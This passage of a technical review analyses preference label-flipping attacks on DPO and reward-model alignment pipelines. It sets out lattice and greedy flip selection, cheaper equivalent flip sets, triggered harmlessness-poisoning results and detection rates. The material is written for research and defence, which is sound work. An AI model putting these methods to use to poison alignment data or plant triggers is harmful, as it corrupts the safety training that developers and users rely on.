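and so $w\approx0.32$. The labels enter only through the total on the right. Any other set of labels with the same total would produce exactly the same model.

Now an attacker flips six close pairs from the longer answer to the shorter one. The total falls by 6 to 72, and the weight falls to 0.20. Flipping two lopsided pairs also lowers the total by 6, so it changes the fit by the same amount with a third as many flips. To remove the effect of length from the model, the attacker must lower the total to 60, which takes 18 flips of close pairs or six flips of lopsided ones.

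When there are several features, each has its own total, and a replacement must match every total. Two flips that produce the required change in length may change politeness or accuracy by the wrong amount.

### Hardness and lower bounds

Finding the right flips is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Even with one feature, the attacker's problem includes subset-sum, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The length example is easy because its numbers are small and whole, but long decimals or hundreds of features can make the problem very hard. An exact solution may not exist, because a finite dataset has only finitely many combinations of flips.

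Hardness in the worst case gives developers little protection. An attacker doesn't need to solve every case, and an approximate sum will often do.

A developer gets more from a lower bound on the number of flips. Yang, Xu and Lai scale the features so that $\psi$ has length at most 1, so a feature difference has length at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The attacker therefore needs

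$$|S|\ge\frac{\|t\|-\varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

They note that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed gradient may take more of them. But the gradient also contains $\beta$. Without the extra penalty $\lambda$, the $\beta$ in front cancels and the bound becomes

$$|S|\ge\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i\sigma\big(-m_i(\theta^\dagger)\big)\Delta_i\Big\|\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon=0.$$

Lowering $\beta$ is therefore not a defense in itself. It still affects the margins inside $\sigma$, and could move the bound in either direction.

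The bound also assumes that every flip has the maximum effect and points straight at the target. A stricter test takes directions into account. Let $B$ be the length of the longest shift vector, and let the coherence $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two of them. No attack with $K$ flips can succeed if

$$(\|t\|-\varepsilon)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

Suppose $B=1$ and the attacker has to cover a distance of 4 exactly. If all the shifts could point the same way ($\mu=1$), this test would require at least 4 flips. With $\mu=0.2$ it requires at least 8, and with perpendicular shifts at least 16. In a real dataset with many near-duplicate pairs, $\mu$ is close to 1 and the stricter test barely raises the minimum.

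### The lattice method

Yang, Xu and Lai propose two ways to search for the flips. The slower one, the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack, uses tools from number theory and cryptography. A lattice is the set of all points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Good approximate methods exist for finding the lattice point nearest to a target.

Using them directly would not work, because a whole number can be 2 or −1, and nobody can flip a label twice or minus one times. The method therefore gives each shift vector an extra coordinate of its own, with value $M$. If $z_i$ is the multiple of $g_i$ in the sum, the squared distance to the target becomes

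$$\Big\|\sum_i z_i g_i-t\Big\|^2+M^2\sum_i z_i^2.$$

When every $z_i$ is 0 or 1, the last term is $M^2$ times the number of flips. The attack then works as follows:

1. Build the lengthened vectors for a chosen $M$.
2. Rewrite the lattice in terms of shorter, more nearly perpendicular vectors, using the LLL algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász.
3. Find a nearby lattice point by rounding one coordinate at a time, a procedure due to László Babai.
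4. Translate the result back into multiples of the original vectors, and replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

The choice of $M$ is awkward. Yang, Xu and Lai proved that a large enough $M$ rules out multiples of 2 or more in the optimal solution. But a large $M$ also discourages flips that the attack needs. If $M$ is greater than the length of $t$, for example, flipping nothing always looks cheaper than flipping even one label. To avoid this, $M$ has to satisfy

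$$\rho_k^2>M^2(K^*-k)\quad\text{for every }k<K^*,$$

where $K^*$ is the true minimum number of flips and $\rho_k$ is the smallest miss that $k$ flips can achieve. In other words, leaving out flips must increase the miss by more than it saves in penalties. Checking this means trying every smaller set of flips, which is feasible only for tiny datasets.

These two requirements conflicted in both tests. On random vectors, the proof that rules out large multiples holds only if $M$ is at least 1.69, while the condition on missing flips holds only if $M$ is below 0.68. On real preference data, the thresholds were 6.72 and 1.32. The method worked in practice only with small values of $M$, where the proof about multiples doesn't apply.

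The proofs also describe the best lattice point, which the rounding procedure may not find. With the usual settings, the procedure's worst-case guarantee for 50 pairs allows a distance more than 200 million times the smallest possible, though the actual results were far better.

### The greedy method

The faster method, the Binary Matching Pursuit Attack, picks one flip at a time. It keeps track of the remainder $r$, the part of $t$ that the chosen flips haven't yet supplied, and starts with $r=t$. At each step it flips the unused pair with the highest score

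$$\frac{|g_i\cdot r|}{\|g_i\|}$$

and subtracts $g_i$ from $r$. It stops when the remainder is small enough or the attack budget runs out.

Dividing by the length of $g_i$ makes the score depend only on direction. In the one-feature example, every pair therefore gets the same score, and the method might choose six flips when two would be enough. It might also flip a label the wrong way, since the score ignores the sign. Such ties are unlikely with many features, but the method still doesn't directly minimize the number of flips.

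Yang, Xu and Lai proved that it finds a hidden set of $K^*$ flips whose shifts sum exactly to $t$ if

$$\mu<\frac{b}{(2K^*-1)B},$$

where $b$ and $B$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest shift vectors. If all the lengths are equal, finding ten flips requires a coherence below 0.053, so no two pairs can have even moderately similar feature differences.

Large datasets can't meet this condition for more than a few flips. The Welch bound implies that among 160,000 directions in a space of 384 features, at least two have a cosine of at least 0.05 in absolute value. The guarantee therefore covers at most ten flips in such a dataset. An attack with thousands of flips may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

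### Tests with a hidden answer

To test both methods, Yang, Xu and Lai picked a random set of flips, added up their shifts, and used the total as $t$. They then checked whether the methods could recover the chosen flips. They ran this test on random vectors and on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which is derived from Reddit. For SHP, they took features from DistilBERT, a small language model, which they kept frozen.

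| Method and data | Pairs | Features | Hidden flips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, random vectors | 20 | 64 | 5 | Nearly perfect for small $M$, then a rapid fall above about 0.68 |
| Lattice, SHP | 50 | 768 | 7 | Nearly perfect for small $M$, then a rapid fall above about 1.32 |
| Greedy, random vectors | 200 | 200 | 1 to 60 | Perfect up to 3 flips, then a gradual decline |
| Greedy, SHP, random pairs | 401 | 768 | 10 | Many wrong choices |
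| Greedy, SHP, dissimilar pairs | 401 | 768 | 10 | More of the flips found, often with almost no remainder |

The coherence was 0.807 for the random SHP pairs and 0.263 for the dissimilar ones. The theorem's guarantee for the greedy method covered only one flip in the random pairs and two in the dissimilar ones, but the method did better than that. On one SHP problem with 50 pairs, both methods found all seven hidden flips, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in 0.00014 seconds.

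However, these tests are easier than they look, because all of them had at least as many features as pairs. The shift vectors are then almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so only one combination can add up to $t$. An attacker can find it by solving linear equations, without any search, and the hidden set is the smallest because no other set works. A real preference dataset usually has many more pairs than features, in which case many different sets of flips can have the same effect.

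The tests also guarantee that some set of flips reaches the target policy, because the target is whatever policy a random set of flips produces, rather than one chosen for its usefulness to an attacker.

A close match between trained policies doesn't show that the search succeeded, because with so few pairs, different sets of flips can produce similar policies. The seven-flip attack moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one, while policies trained on the recovered and hidden flips generally differed by about 0.012. This smaller distance hardly grew even when a bad choice of $M$ made the lattice method miss most of the hidden flips.

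*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a later experiment by the same researchers that is closer to a realistic attack. They used 160,000 pairs from SHP with only 384 features, and chose a target without knowing whether any flips could reach it. The target's weights were as far from the reference policy's as the clean model's were, but in the opposite direction. The greedy method flipped 48,000 labels, or 30 percent, and the total shift from those flips missed $t$ by 9.4 percent of $t$'s length.

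| Choice of 48,000 flips | Divergence from the clean policy |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.041 |
| Largest feature differences | 0.155 |
| Greedy method | 0.289 |

These figures are average Kullback–Leibler divergences over 100 candidate answers to each test prompt. The greedy method moved the policy about seven times as far as random flips and almost twice as far as flipping the most influential pairs regardless of direction. Only 42 percent of the greedy method's flips were among the 48,000 pairs with the largest feature differences, so direction mattered.

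The attack still fell short of its target. The target weights were about 40.3 away from the clean weights, but the attacked model's weights ended up only 30.7 away from the clean ones, leaving them at least 9.6 from the target. A flat loss could explain why a 9.4 percent miss in the gradient left such a large gap, and incomplete training could have contributed. The experiment shows that the greedy method can choose influential flips from a large dataset, but not how few flips would have been enough. Its poison rate is extreme, and Yang, Xu and Lai describe it as a stress test.

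### Cheaper flips with the same effect

Kusaka and colleagues avoid the hard search by treating labels as probabilities. For each of $N$ pairs, let $p_i$ be the chance that the label favors the first answer, and let $\Delta_i$ now be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, whichever won. A linear reward model with weights $v$ minimizes its expected loss when

$$\sum_i\Delta_i\,p_i=\sum_i\Delta_i\,\sigma(v\cdot\Delta_i).$$

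This is the equation from the length example with more features. The labels matter only through the sums on the left, one for each of the $n$ features.

Suppose that some existing attack changes the original probabilities $p^O$ to $p^A$. Any other change $\zeta$ that produces the same sums will lead to the same reward model, so the attacker can look for the cheapest one:

$$\min_\zeta\sum_i|\zeta_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\Delta_i\zeta_i=\sum_i\Delta_i\,(p^A_i-p^O_i),\qquad 0\le p^O_i+\zeta_i\le1.$$

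This is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently even with many variables. It requires the feature differences in the dataset to span every difference the model could encounter. Otherwise, two reward models might agree on all the training pairs but disagree on other pairs.

If labels are treated as probabilities, the attacker can also reach any target that the reward model can represent. They can do this by setting each label's probability to the one that the target reward model would predict, though this may require large changes to the labels.

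The attacker can save the most flips when a dataset has many pairs and few features. With $N$ labels to adjust and only $n$ sums to preserve, the attacker has at least $N-n$ independent ways to change the labels without affecting the model. Adding features reduces this freedom. Kusaka and colleagues proved that extending a set of features never lowers the number of flips needed to reach the same target, as long as the features stay fixed. They suggest that models with more features are more robust to label flipping. This comparison holds for a given target and doesn't mean that every large model is safer than every small one.

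They also derived limits on the savings. Let $a=p^A-p^O$ be the original attack and $\bar a$ its projection, the part of $a$ that affects the feature sums. The cheapest attack costs at least

$$\frac{\sum_i\bar a_i^{\,2}}{\max_i|\bar a_i|}.$$

In the length example with six flips, the projection spreads the change over all 80 pairs, changing each close pair by 0.025 and each lopsided pair by 0.075. The numerator is 0.15 and the maximum is 0.075, so the lower bound is 2, which equals the number of flips needed. The projection's changes add up to 3, but the attacker couldn't make them all, because some would reduce support for the longer answer in pairs where that support is already zero.

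The upper bound is the cost of a mix of the original attack and its projection, in proportions that keep every probability between 0 and 1. If each pair has a single label of 0 or 1, mixing is usually impossible, and the upper bound is just the cost of the original attack. In simulations with random features, the projection's cost was a good estimate of the upper bound whenever it was lower than the original attack's cost. This estimate was about three to four times the lower bound, and the costs of the improved attacks fell between the two.

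The attack needed noticeably less flipping once there were about five times as many pairs as features. After solving the optimization problem, the attacker still has to round the resulting probabilities to labels. With one label per pair and a large dataset, rounding changed the reward model's predicted preferences by about a tenth of the original attack's total effect. Having several labels per pair reduced this error because the attacker could flip only some of them.

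### Cutting the cost of RankPoison

Kusaka and colleagues applied this method to their DPO version of RankPoison, computing the smaller set of flips from the models' features before training. The table shows the reduction in flips and the average increase in answer length compared with a model trained on clean labels.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Length increase, original attack | Length increase, cheaper attack |
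|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The reduction in flips grows with the number of pairs per feature in every row, as the theory predicts. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the attack drops from about 8,040 flips to 5,600, or from 5 to 3.5 percent of the labels.

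On a third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, the method did not reduce the number of flips. That dataset had about 3,056 training pairs, while even the smallest model had 3,072 features. When there are fewer pairs than features, normally only the original attack produces the required sums. The same condition made the tests with hidden flips so easy.

The attack with fewer flips did not always preserve the effect. On HH-RLHF, it produced shorter answers than the original attack in all three models, though the difference was within the margin of error for both versions of Llama 2. For Phi-3.5-mini, removing less than a third of the flips clearly cut the length increase by half. For Llama 2 13B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the smaller attack made answers longer than the original did. Neither change should have happened if the two sets of flips were equivalent.

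Rounding is one possible cause. A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with at most $n$ fractional labels. For Phi-3.5-mini, that allows up to 3,072 fractional labels, which is a lot compared with the 5,600 remaining flips. Changes in the model's features during training are another possible cause.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining effect comes from choosing the flips well, because the comparison doesn't include an ordinary RankPoison attack with the smaller budget. If RankPoison alone produced the same increase in length by flipping 3.5 percent of the labels, the linear program would have added nothing useful. That comparison would be especially informative for Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF.

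### What an attacker would need in practice

Both methods assume that the attacker knows the model's features, which a contractor labeling data for a private model probably wouldn't know. The attacker also needs the whole dataset, the reference policy, and the values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to compute the target sum $t$.

Replacing one set of flips with a smaller one requires less information, because the attacker only has to match the feature sums of the original flips. Labels they leave alone don't affect this comparison. In principle, someone who controls part of the dataset could therefore use the method on that part, but they would remove few flips unless they controlled more pairs than the model has features. If the model has 4,096 features, a contractor with 430 pairs would normally remove none, while a labeling vendor with 100,000 pairs could remove a great many.

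Exact optimization matters more for reaching a target policy than for replacing one set of flips with another. If training stops early, the model may still be far from the target. But two sets of flips with the same total shift change the gradient equally at every point, so a log-linear model trained by gradient descent on the full dataset follows the same path with either set, and the sets are interchangeable whenever training stops. Ordinary training uses small random batches, so the paths match only on average.

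Using probabilities instead of whole labels matters most when each pair has one label and the attack is small. If the attacker needs only a few flips, most of the solution may be fractional. In a large attack on a dataset with few features, nearly all the labels in an optimal solution are already 0 or 1.

### Training the whole network

The constant shift disappears once training changes the features. For any differentiable policy, Yang, Xu and Lai show that a flip adds

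$$g_i(\theta)=\beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\big]$$

to the gradient. This formula is still exact, but its value now depends on the current parameters. An attacker can compute it at the target and choose flips that make the total gradient zero there. However, the loss of a neural network can have many points with zero gradient, and training may end at a different one. The attacker would also need a separate gradient for every pair, each with as many entries as the model has parameters unless they compress it.

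For a linear reward model with fixed features, the shift is still constant but lacks the factor $\beta$. The guarantee then covers only the reward model, and PPO may not reach the policy that the reward model implies.

Kusaka and colleagues analyze the worst case for a developer who trains the features as well. Several reward models may then fit the same labels equally well, so they count an attack as successful if the target is one of them, even if training would actually find another. In the extreme case, the network reorganizes its features so that the only thing that matters about a pair is the score gap $s_i$ that the target reward model gives its two answers. The attacker then has to match a single sum:

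$$\sum_i s_i\,\zeta_i=\sum_i s_i\,(p^A_i-p^O_i).$$

As in the length example, but with the target's score gap in place of length, a few flips on pairs with large gaps can replace many on pairs with small gaps. The result gives the developer a lower bound on the number of flips needed with any set of features that can represent the target. Kusaka and colleagues call the bound conservative because a real network may be unable to arrange its features to reach it, and training may settle on a different solution.

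The experiments with RankPoison are the best evidence so far about fully trained networks. In all six combinations of model and dataset, flips chosen as if the features were fixed still made answers longer. These flips did not reliably reproduce the original attack's effect, and the experiments did not measure the smallest number of flips that would. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* goes beyond log-linear policies only in experiments on small models, which Yang, Xu and Lai describe as preliminary.

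## Whether DPO is easier to poison than a reward-model pipeline

RankPoison made answers longer under both DPO and PPO, so an attacker can corrupt either kind of training. Researchers disagree about which one takes fewer changed labels to corrupt.

To compare them, let $b(\pi)$ measure the behavior that interests the attacker, such as the average harmfulness of a policy's answers, and let $\pi_M(D)$ be the policy that training method $M$ produces from dataset $D$. The method's susceptibility is the smallest number of flips that shifts the behavior by a given amount $\delta$:

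$$N_M(\delta)=\min_S|S|\quad\text{subject to}\quad b\big(\pi_M(D^S)\big)-b\big(\pi_M(D)\big)\ge\delta.$$

DPO is easier to poison than a reward-model pipeline if its $N_M(\delta)$ is lower when both methods start from the same data and reference policy. For attacks that also add text, one can count changed or added pairs instead.

A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the minimum number of changes needed to poison a pipeline. If an attack works with 212 changes, a better one might work with 50. Showing that DPO is easier to poison would therefore require a successful attack on DPO that uses fewer changes than the proven minimum for a reward-model pipeline.

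In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that DPO is easier to poison because it trains the policy directly on the labels, while a reward model and PPO might dilute a carefully chosen attack. Nika and colleagues proved that DPO can be harder to poison when the attacker's target is far from the reference policy, though their proof depends on a penalty for moving the policy's weights. Other theorists treat the two methods as equivalent, which is correct if the models can represent the ideal reward and policy and training reaches the exact optimum.

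### Choosing flips by DPO score

Pathmanathan and colleagues' main attack begins by training a DPO policy on the clean data. It then gives each pair a score,

$$s_i=h_{\text{clean}}(x_i,y_{w,i})-h_{\text{clean}}(x_i,y_{l,i}),$$

and flips the pairs with the highest scores. Here $h_{\text{clean}}$ is the reward implied by the clean policy, so the score is simply the clean model's margin. Since a flip adds the margin to a pair's loss, the attack chooses the flips that the clean model would fit worst, much like the first pass of ALFA.

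For a log-linear policy, the margin is $\beta(\theta_{\text{clean}}-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot\Delta_i$, which measures how far a pair's feature difference points in the direction that clean training moved the weights. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins therefore pushes hardest against what the model learned. This helps an attacker who wants to undo harmlessness training, but not one who wants the model to praise a particular product.

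The researchers used 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to 200 test prompts from 1 to 5. A clean reward model also scored answers to each prompt with and without a trigger, and a larger difference meant a stronger attack. The table shows the results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data.

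| Poison rate | GPT-4 rating, random choice | GPT-4 rating, DPO score | Reward difference, random choice | Reward difference, DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

With 0.5 percent of the pairs poisoned, or about 212, choosing them by DPO score raised the rating to 3.42, while choosing them at random left it at 2.26. Random choice needed 4 percent of the pairs, about 1,700, to reach the same rating. The exact reduction in poisoned pairs is uncertain because the ratings are noisy. With random choice, for example, the GPT-4 rating fell when the poisoned share increased from 4 to 5 percent, even though the reward difference rose.

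The result at 0.5 percent also depends on long training. After two passes, choosing by DPO score gave a rating of only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random choice. At 4 percent, choosing by DPO score had raised the rating to 4.18 after the same number of passes.

In these attacks, the attacker flipped the label of every poisoned pair and also added a trigger to the end of the prompt. The trigger makes the attack much easier because no honest pair contains it, so the attacker controls every label on prompts with the trigger. An attacker who can only flip labels must compete with honest labels on similar prompts.

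Without a trigger, attacks on Mistral needed far more flips. Flipping 25 percent of the pairs, selected by DPO score, had about the same effect as flipping 50 percent at random, which leaves each label equally likely to be right or wrong and so removes all information from the labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues call flipping 25 percent impractical in the real world.

"Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment? Maybe More So Than You Think" compares poisoning 0.5 percent of the preference data for DPO with at least 4 percent for PPO. The paper includes no PPO experiments and takes that figure from an earlier study of triggered attacks by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr. When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, DPO also needed about 4 to 5 percent, so the claimed difference comes entirely from how the attacker chose the pairs.

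Some evidence suggests that choosing which pairs to poison helps less against PPO than against DPO. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning the pairs with the largest reward gaps, but this did not make their attack more efficient. That rule closely resembles choosing pairs by DPO score. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make it robust to such choices. This is a reasonable guess, but the failure of one selection rule doesn't rule out a better one.

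Comparing percentages across studies can also give the opposite answer. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward-model safety, cites 0.5 percent for DPO next to the 0.3 percent that Wu and colleagues needed to promote one answer in a reward model. The DPO figure is for a broad change in a policy with a trigger, while the reward-model figure is for a change in a single answer's score, so the lower percentage doesn't show that the reward-model pipeline is easier to poison.

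### Other ways to choose the pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried choosing pairs by the direction of their gradients. They averaged the gradients of all pairs under the clean model and picked the pairs whose gradients pointed furthest along that average. To save memory, they used only the gradients of a small set of added parameters and compressed them. This method worked better than choosing pairs at random but worse than choosing them by DPO score. One possible reason is that the average gradient is close to zero once training has converged, so its direction may carry little information.

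Combining DPO scores with gradients did not help either. For Mistral, using gradients to narrow the 5 percent of pairs with the highest DPO scores down to 0.5 percent gave a reward difference of 0.55, compared with 1.62 for the 0.5 percent with the highest scores. Spreading the flips across different kinds of prompts also did not consistently help.

An attacker who doesn't know the developer's model could compute scores on a different one, but the highest-scoring pairs varied a great deal between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent of pairs, far more than the 0.5 percent expected by chance, but Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either. Low overlap suggests that attacks would transfer poorly between models, but Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't test this, and different sets of flips can have similar effects.

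How the attacker chooses which pairs to poison also affects detection. For a Mistral model trained on data that was 5 percent poisoned, removing the 10 percent of pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60 percent of the poisoned pairs when they were chosen by DPO score. About 70 percent of the removed pairs would have been clean, and the method did much worse when the poisoned pairs were chosen at random or by gradient. Removing the pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs, as did looking for clusters in the gradients or unusual internal representations.

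### When distance from the reference policy protects DPO

Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who adds preference pairs to a dataset and can choose any feature difference between the two answers in a pair. The developer trains a log-linear policy using DPO with an extra penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of pairs the attacker must add.

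At the trained weights $\hat\theta$, the penalty must balance the pull of all the pairs:

$$\lambda(\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})=\sum_i\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\Delta_i.$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ gives

$$\lambda\|\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2=\sum_i m_i\,\sigma(-m_i).$$

Each term on the right is at most $\xi\approx0.278$, whatever the margin. A pair with a small margin adds little to the sum, and so does one with a very large margin, because the model already fits it. Moving the weights a distance $R$ therefore takes at least $\lambda R^2/\xi$ pairs in total. If the dataset already has $n$ pairs, the attacker must add at least

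$$\frac{\lambda R^2}{\xi}-n,$$

where $R$ is the distance from the reference weights to the target weights, minus the error that the attacker can tolerate. Nika and colleagues' version also rounds up to an even number.

The bound rules nothing out when $\lambda R^2/\xi$ is no larger than $n$. With 10,000 existing pairs and $\lambda=1$, it is informative only when $R$ exceeds about 53. In the earlier experiment with 160,000 Reddit comparisons, the target was about 20 from the reference weights, so the bound would be informative only if $\lambda$ exceeded about 110.

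For the reward-model pipeline, Nika and colleagues proved an upper bound. On single-turn prompts, an attacker can always succeed with about

$$\frac{\lambda\|v^\dagger\|^2+2n\|v^\dagger\|}{\xi}$$

added pairs, where $v^\dagger$ is the list of reward weights that leads to the target policy. Dividing the lower bound for DPO by this upper bound gives

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda R^2-\xi n}{\lambda\|v^\dagger\|^2+2n\|v^\dagger\|}.$$

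An attack on DPO needs at least $\kappa$ times as many added pairs as an attack on the reward-model pipeline, so DPO is harder to poison if $\kappa$ is greater than 1. If $\kappa$ is less than 1, the theorem doesn't show which method is harder to poison, because the true numbers of pairs needed could be far from the bounds.

If both models use the same features, the reward an attacker has to implant is $\beta$ times the difference between the target's log-probabilities and the reference policy's, so the reward weights have length $\beta R$. With $n=10{,}000$, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a target at distance $R=200$ gives $\kappa\approx0.09$. The theorem shows that DPO is harder only beyond a distance of about 2,000. At that distance, a pair whose feature difference has length 1 could have a margin of 200, an implausibly confident preference.

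The advantage looks much larger when the attacker supplies the whole dataset. Then $n=0$ and $\kappa=1/\beta^2$, so with $\beta=0.1$, DPO needs 100 times as many pairs. But Nika and colleagues apply the same $\lambda$ to the policy weights in DPO and to the reward weights in the pipeline. Substituting $v=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ turns the DPO loss into the reward-model loss with a penalty of $\lambda/\beta^2$, so DPO is harder to move in this example only because its penalty is effectively 100 times as strong. The standard DPO loss does not include this penalty, and with $\lambda=0$ the bound is vacuous.

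The result is even less useful for label flips. Flipping leaves the number of pairs at $n$, so the calculation above limits how far any set of labels can move the weights:

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|\le\sqrt{\xi n/\lambda}.$$

The lower bound on added pairs is informative only for targets beyond this distance, and no number of label flips can reach those targets. Nika and colleagues leave label-flipping attacks to future work.

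### When both methods produce the same policy

The substitution $v=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ also shows why the two methods can be equally easy to poison. Without the penalty, a linear reward model and a log-linear DPO policy with the same features solve the same logistic regression, so any set of flips changes the fitted weights $v$ equally in both. Optimizing the learned reward exactly with the same $\beta$ then gives the same policy as DPO.

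Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, use this connection to study an adversary who sees the whole dataset and can set a limited fraction of labels to any value. For both DPO and RLHF, they limit the damage to the final policy by limiting the error in the estimated regression weights. Kusaka and colleagues likewise treat the best policies under the two methods as the same when they calculate the minimum cost of an attack.

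Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved a version of this result that does not assume linear models. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy, both methods perform equally well with unlimited data and exact optimization.

They also examined what happens when a model is too limited:

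- If only the policy is too limited, the reward-model pipeline does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. It can learn the correct reward and then find the best policy available.
- If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because errors in a separate reward model can't mislead it.
- If both are too limited, either method can do better, depending on which learns the more accurate reward.

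Shi and colleagues did not study attacks, but their results imply that a method that learns the true reward well from honest labels will also learn a false reward well from poisoned labels, provided the poisoned labels follow it consistently. For example, a small reward model might fail to represent a subtle political bias that a large policy could learn through DPO. Such a size difference is realistic, since Shi and colleagues note that Ouyang and colleagues paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. The limitation that helps the small model resist the attack could also make it miss subtle but honest preferences.

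The argument is weaker when only a few labels are false, because the whole dataset then follows neither the true reward nor the attacker's.

DPO can also do worse than a reward-model pipeline when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the true reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can have an error of roughly $k\log d/n$. With 4,096 features, 10 relevant ones and 100,000 comparisons, these expressions are about 0.041 and 0.0008, ignoring constants. The errors differ because a reward that depends on a few features may correspond to a policy that depends on many.

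Such a reward model might be unaffected by an attack that makes small changes to hundreds of features. It would offer less protection against RankPoison, since length is the kind of strong, simple feature it tends to use. Ordinary reward models don't explicitly limit the number of features they use, so it is unclear how much of this advantage they have.

### What a reward model can smooth out or amplify

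In a reward-model pipeline, a flipped label affects behavior only if it changes the scores of answers that the policy generates during PPO. If the policy almost never generates the answer the attacker wants, PPO may not sample it often enough to learn from its inflated score. DPO trains directly on the answers in the dataset, including ones the policy would rarely generate. This could make narrow attacks easier under DPO, especially when PPO training is short.

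PPO can also amplify a small error in the reward model, because it keeps training the model toward answers with higher scores. It did so with RankPoison, where the poisoned reward model did not score long answers meaningfully higher.

A model trained with DPO can learn a poisoned preference without generating the attacker's answer very often. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which mainly studies poisoned fine-tuning data, also tests DPO with 10 percent of the pairs poisoned. After one pass through the data, both models tested assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the alternative on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. The attack's success rate in generated text rose but remained limited.

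One possible explanation in the paper is that DPO trains only the relative preference between two answers. Suppose training makes the attacker's answer 10 times less likely and the other answer 1,000 times less likely. The margin rises by $\beta\ln100$, so the loss falls, even though the model is now less likely to write what the attacker wants. A developer who looks only at DPO's implied preferences could therefore overestimate how well an attack worked, as could someone who tests only a reward model.

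### Why lowering β can help an attacker

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that triggered attacks on Llama 2 worked better when $\beta$ was lower. They explain that a lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy. This seems to conflict with *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, where Yang, Xu and Lai note that with a smaller $\beta$ each flip changes the gradient less, and the attacker may need to flip more labels.

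Both statements can be true because how far a flip moves the weights depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the gradient. In a log-linear policy, a flip shifts the gradient in proportion to $\beta$, but the curvature of the DPO loss is proportional to $\beta^2$. The weights move roughly in proportion to the gradient shift divided by the curvature, or $1/\beta$. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the gradient shift to one fifth and the curvature to one twenty-fifth, so the weights move about five times as far.

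The earlier vote between answers A and B shows the effect on behavior. Of 100 annotators, 70 prefer A, and the reference policy writes both answers equally often. Suppose the attacker wants the trained policy to write B at least twice as often as A:

| β | A compared with B, original labels | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,800 times as likely | 22 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 times as likely | 29 |
| 1 | 2.3 times as likely | 37 |

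The attacker needs 20 flips to reach a tie at any value of $\beta$. With a low $\beta$, a tiny majority for B then produces a strong preference in the policy, so two more flips are enough. With a high $\beta$, the attacker needs a substantial majority.

The extra penalty $\lambda$ can reverse this pattern. With one feature, the movement caused by a flip is approximately proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta^2C+\lambda},$$

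where $\beta^2C$ is the curvature from the preference pairs. When $\lambda$ is much larger than $\beta^2C$, lowering $\beta$ does weaken the attack. When it is much smaller, lowering $\beta$ strengthens it. Standard DPO has no such penalty, which fits the experimental result.

The effect of $\beta$ also depends on how developers train the model. Because $\beta$ multiplies every gradient, a low $\beta$ could leave the policy closer to where it started under plain gradient descent stopped early. Pathmanathan and colleagues used RMSprop, which largely cancels this factor by dividing each gradient by its recent typical size. With a low $\beta$, however, the policy must still move further before its margins are large enough for learning to slow down, which probably explains why the attack grew stronger.

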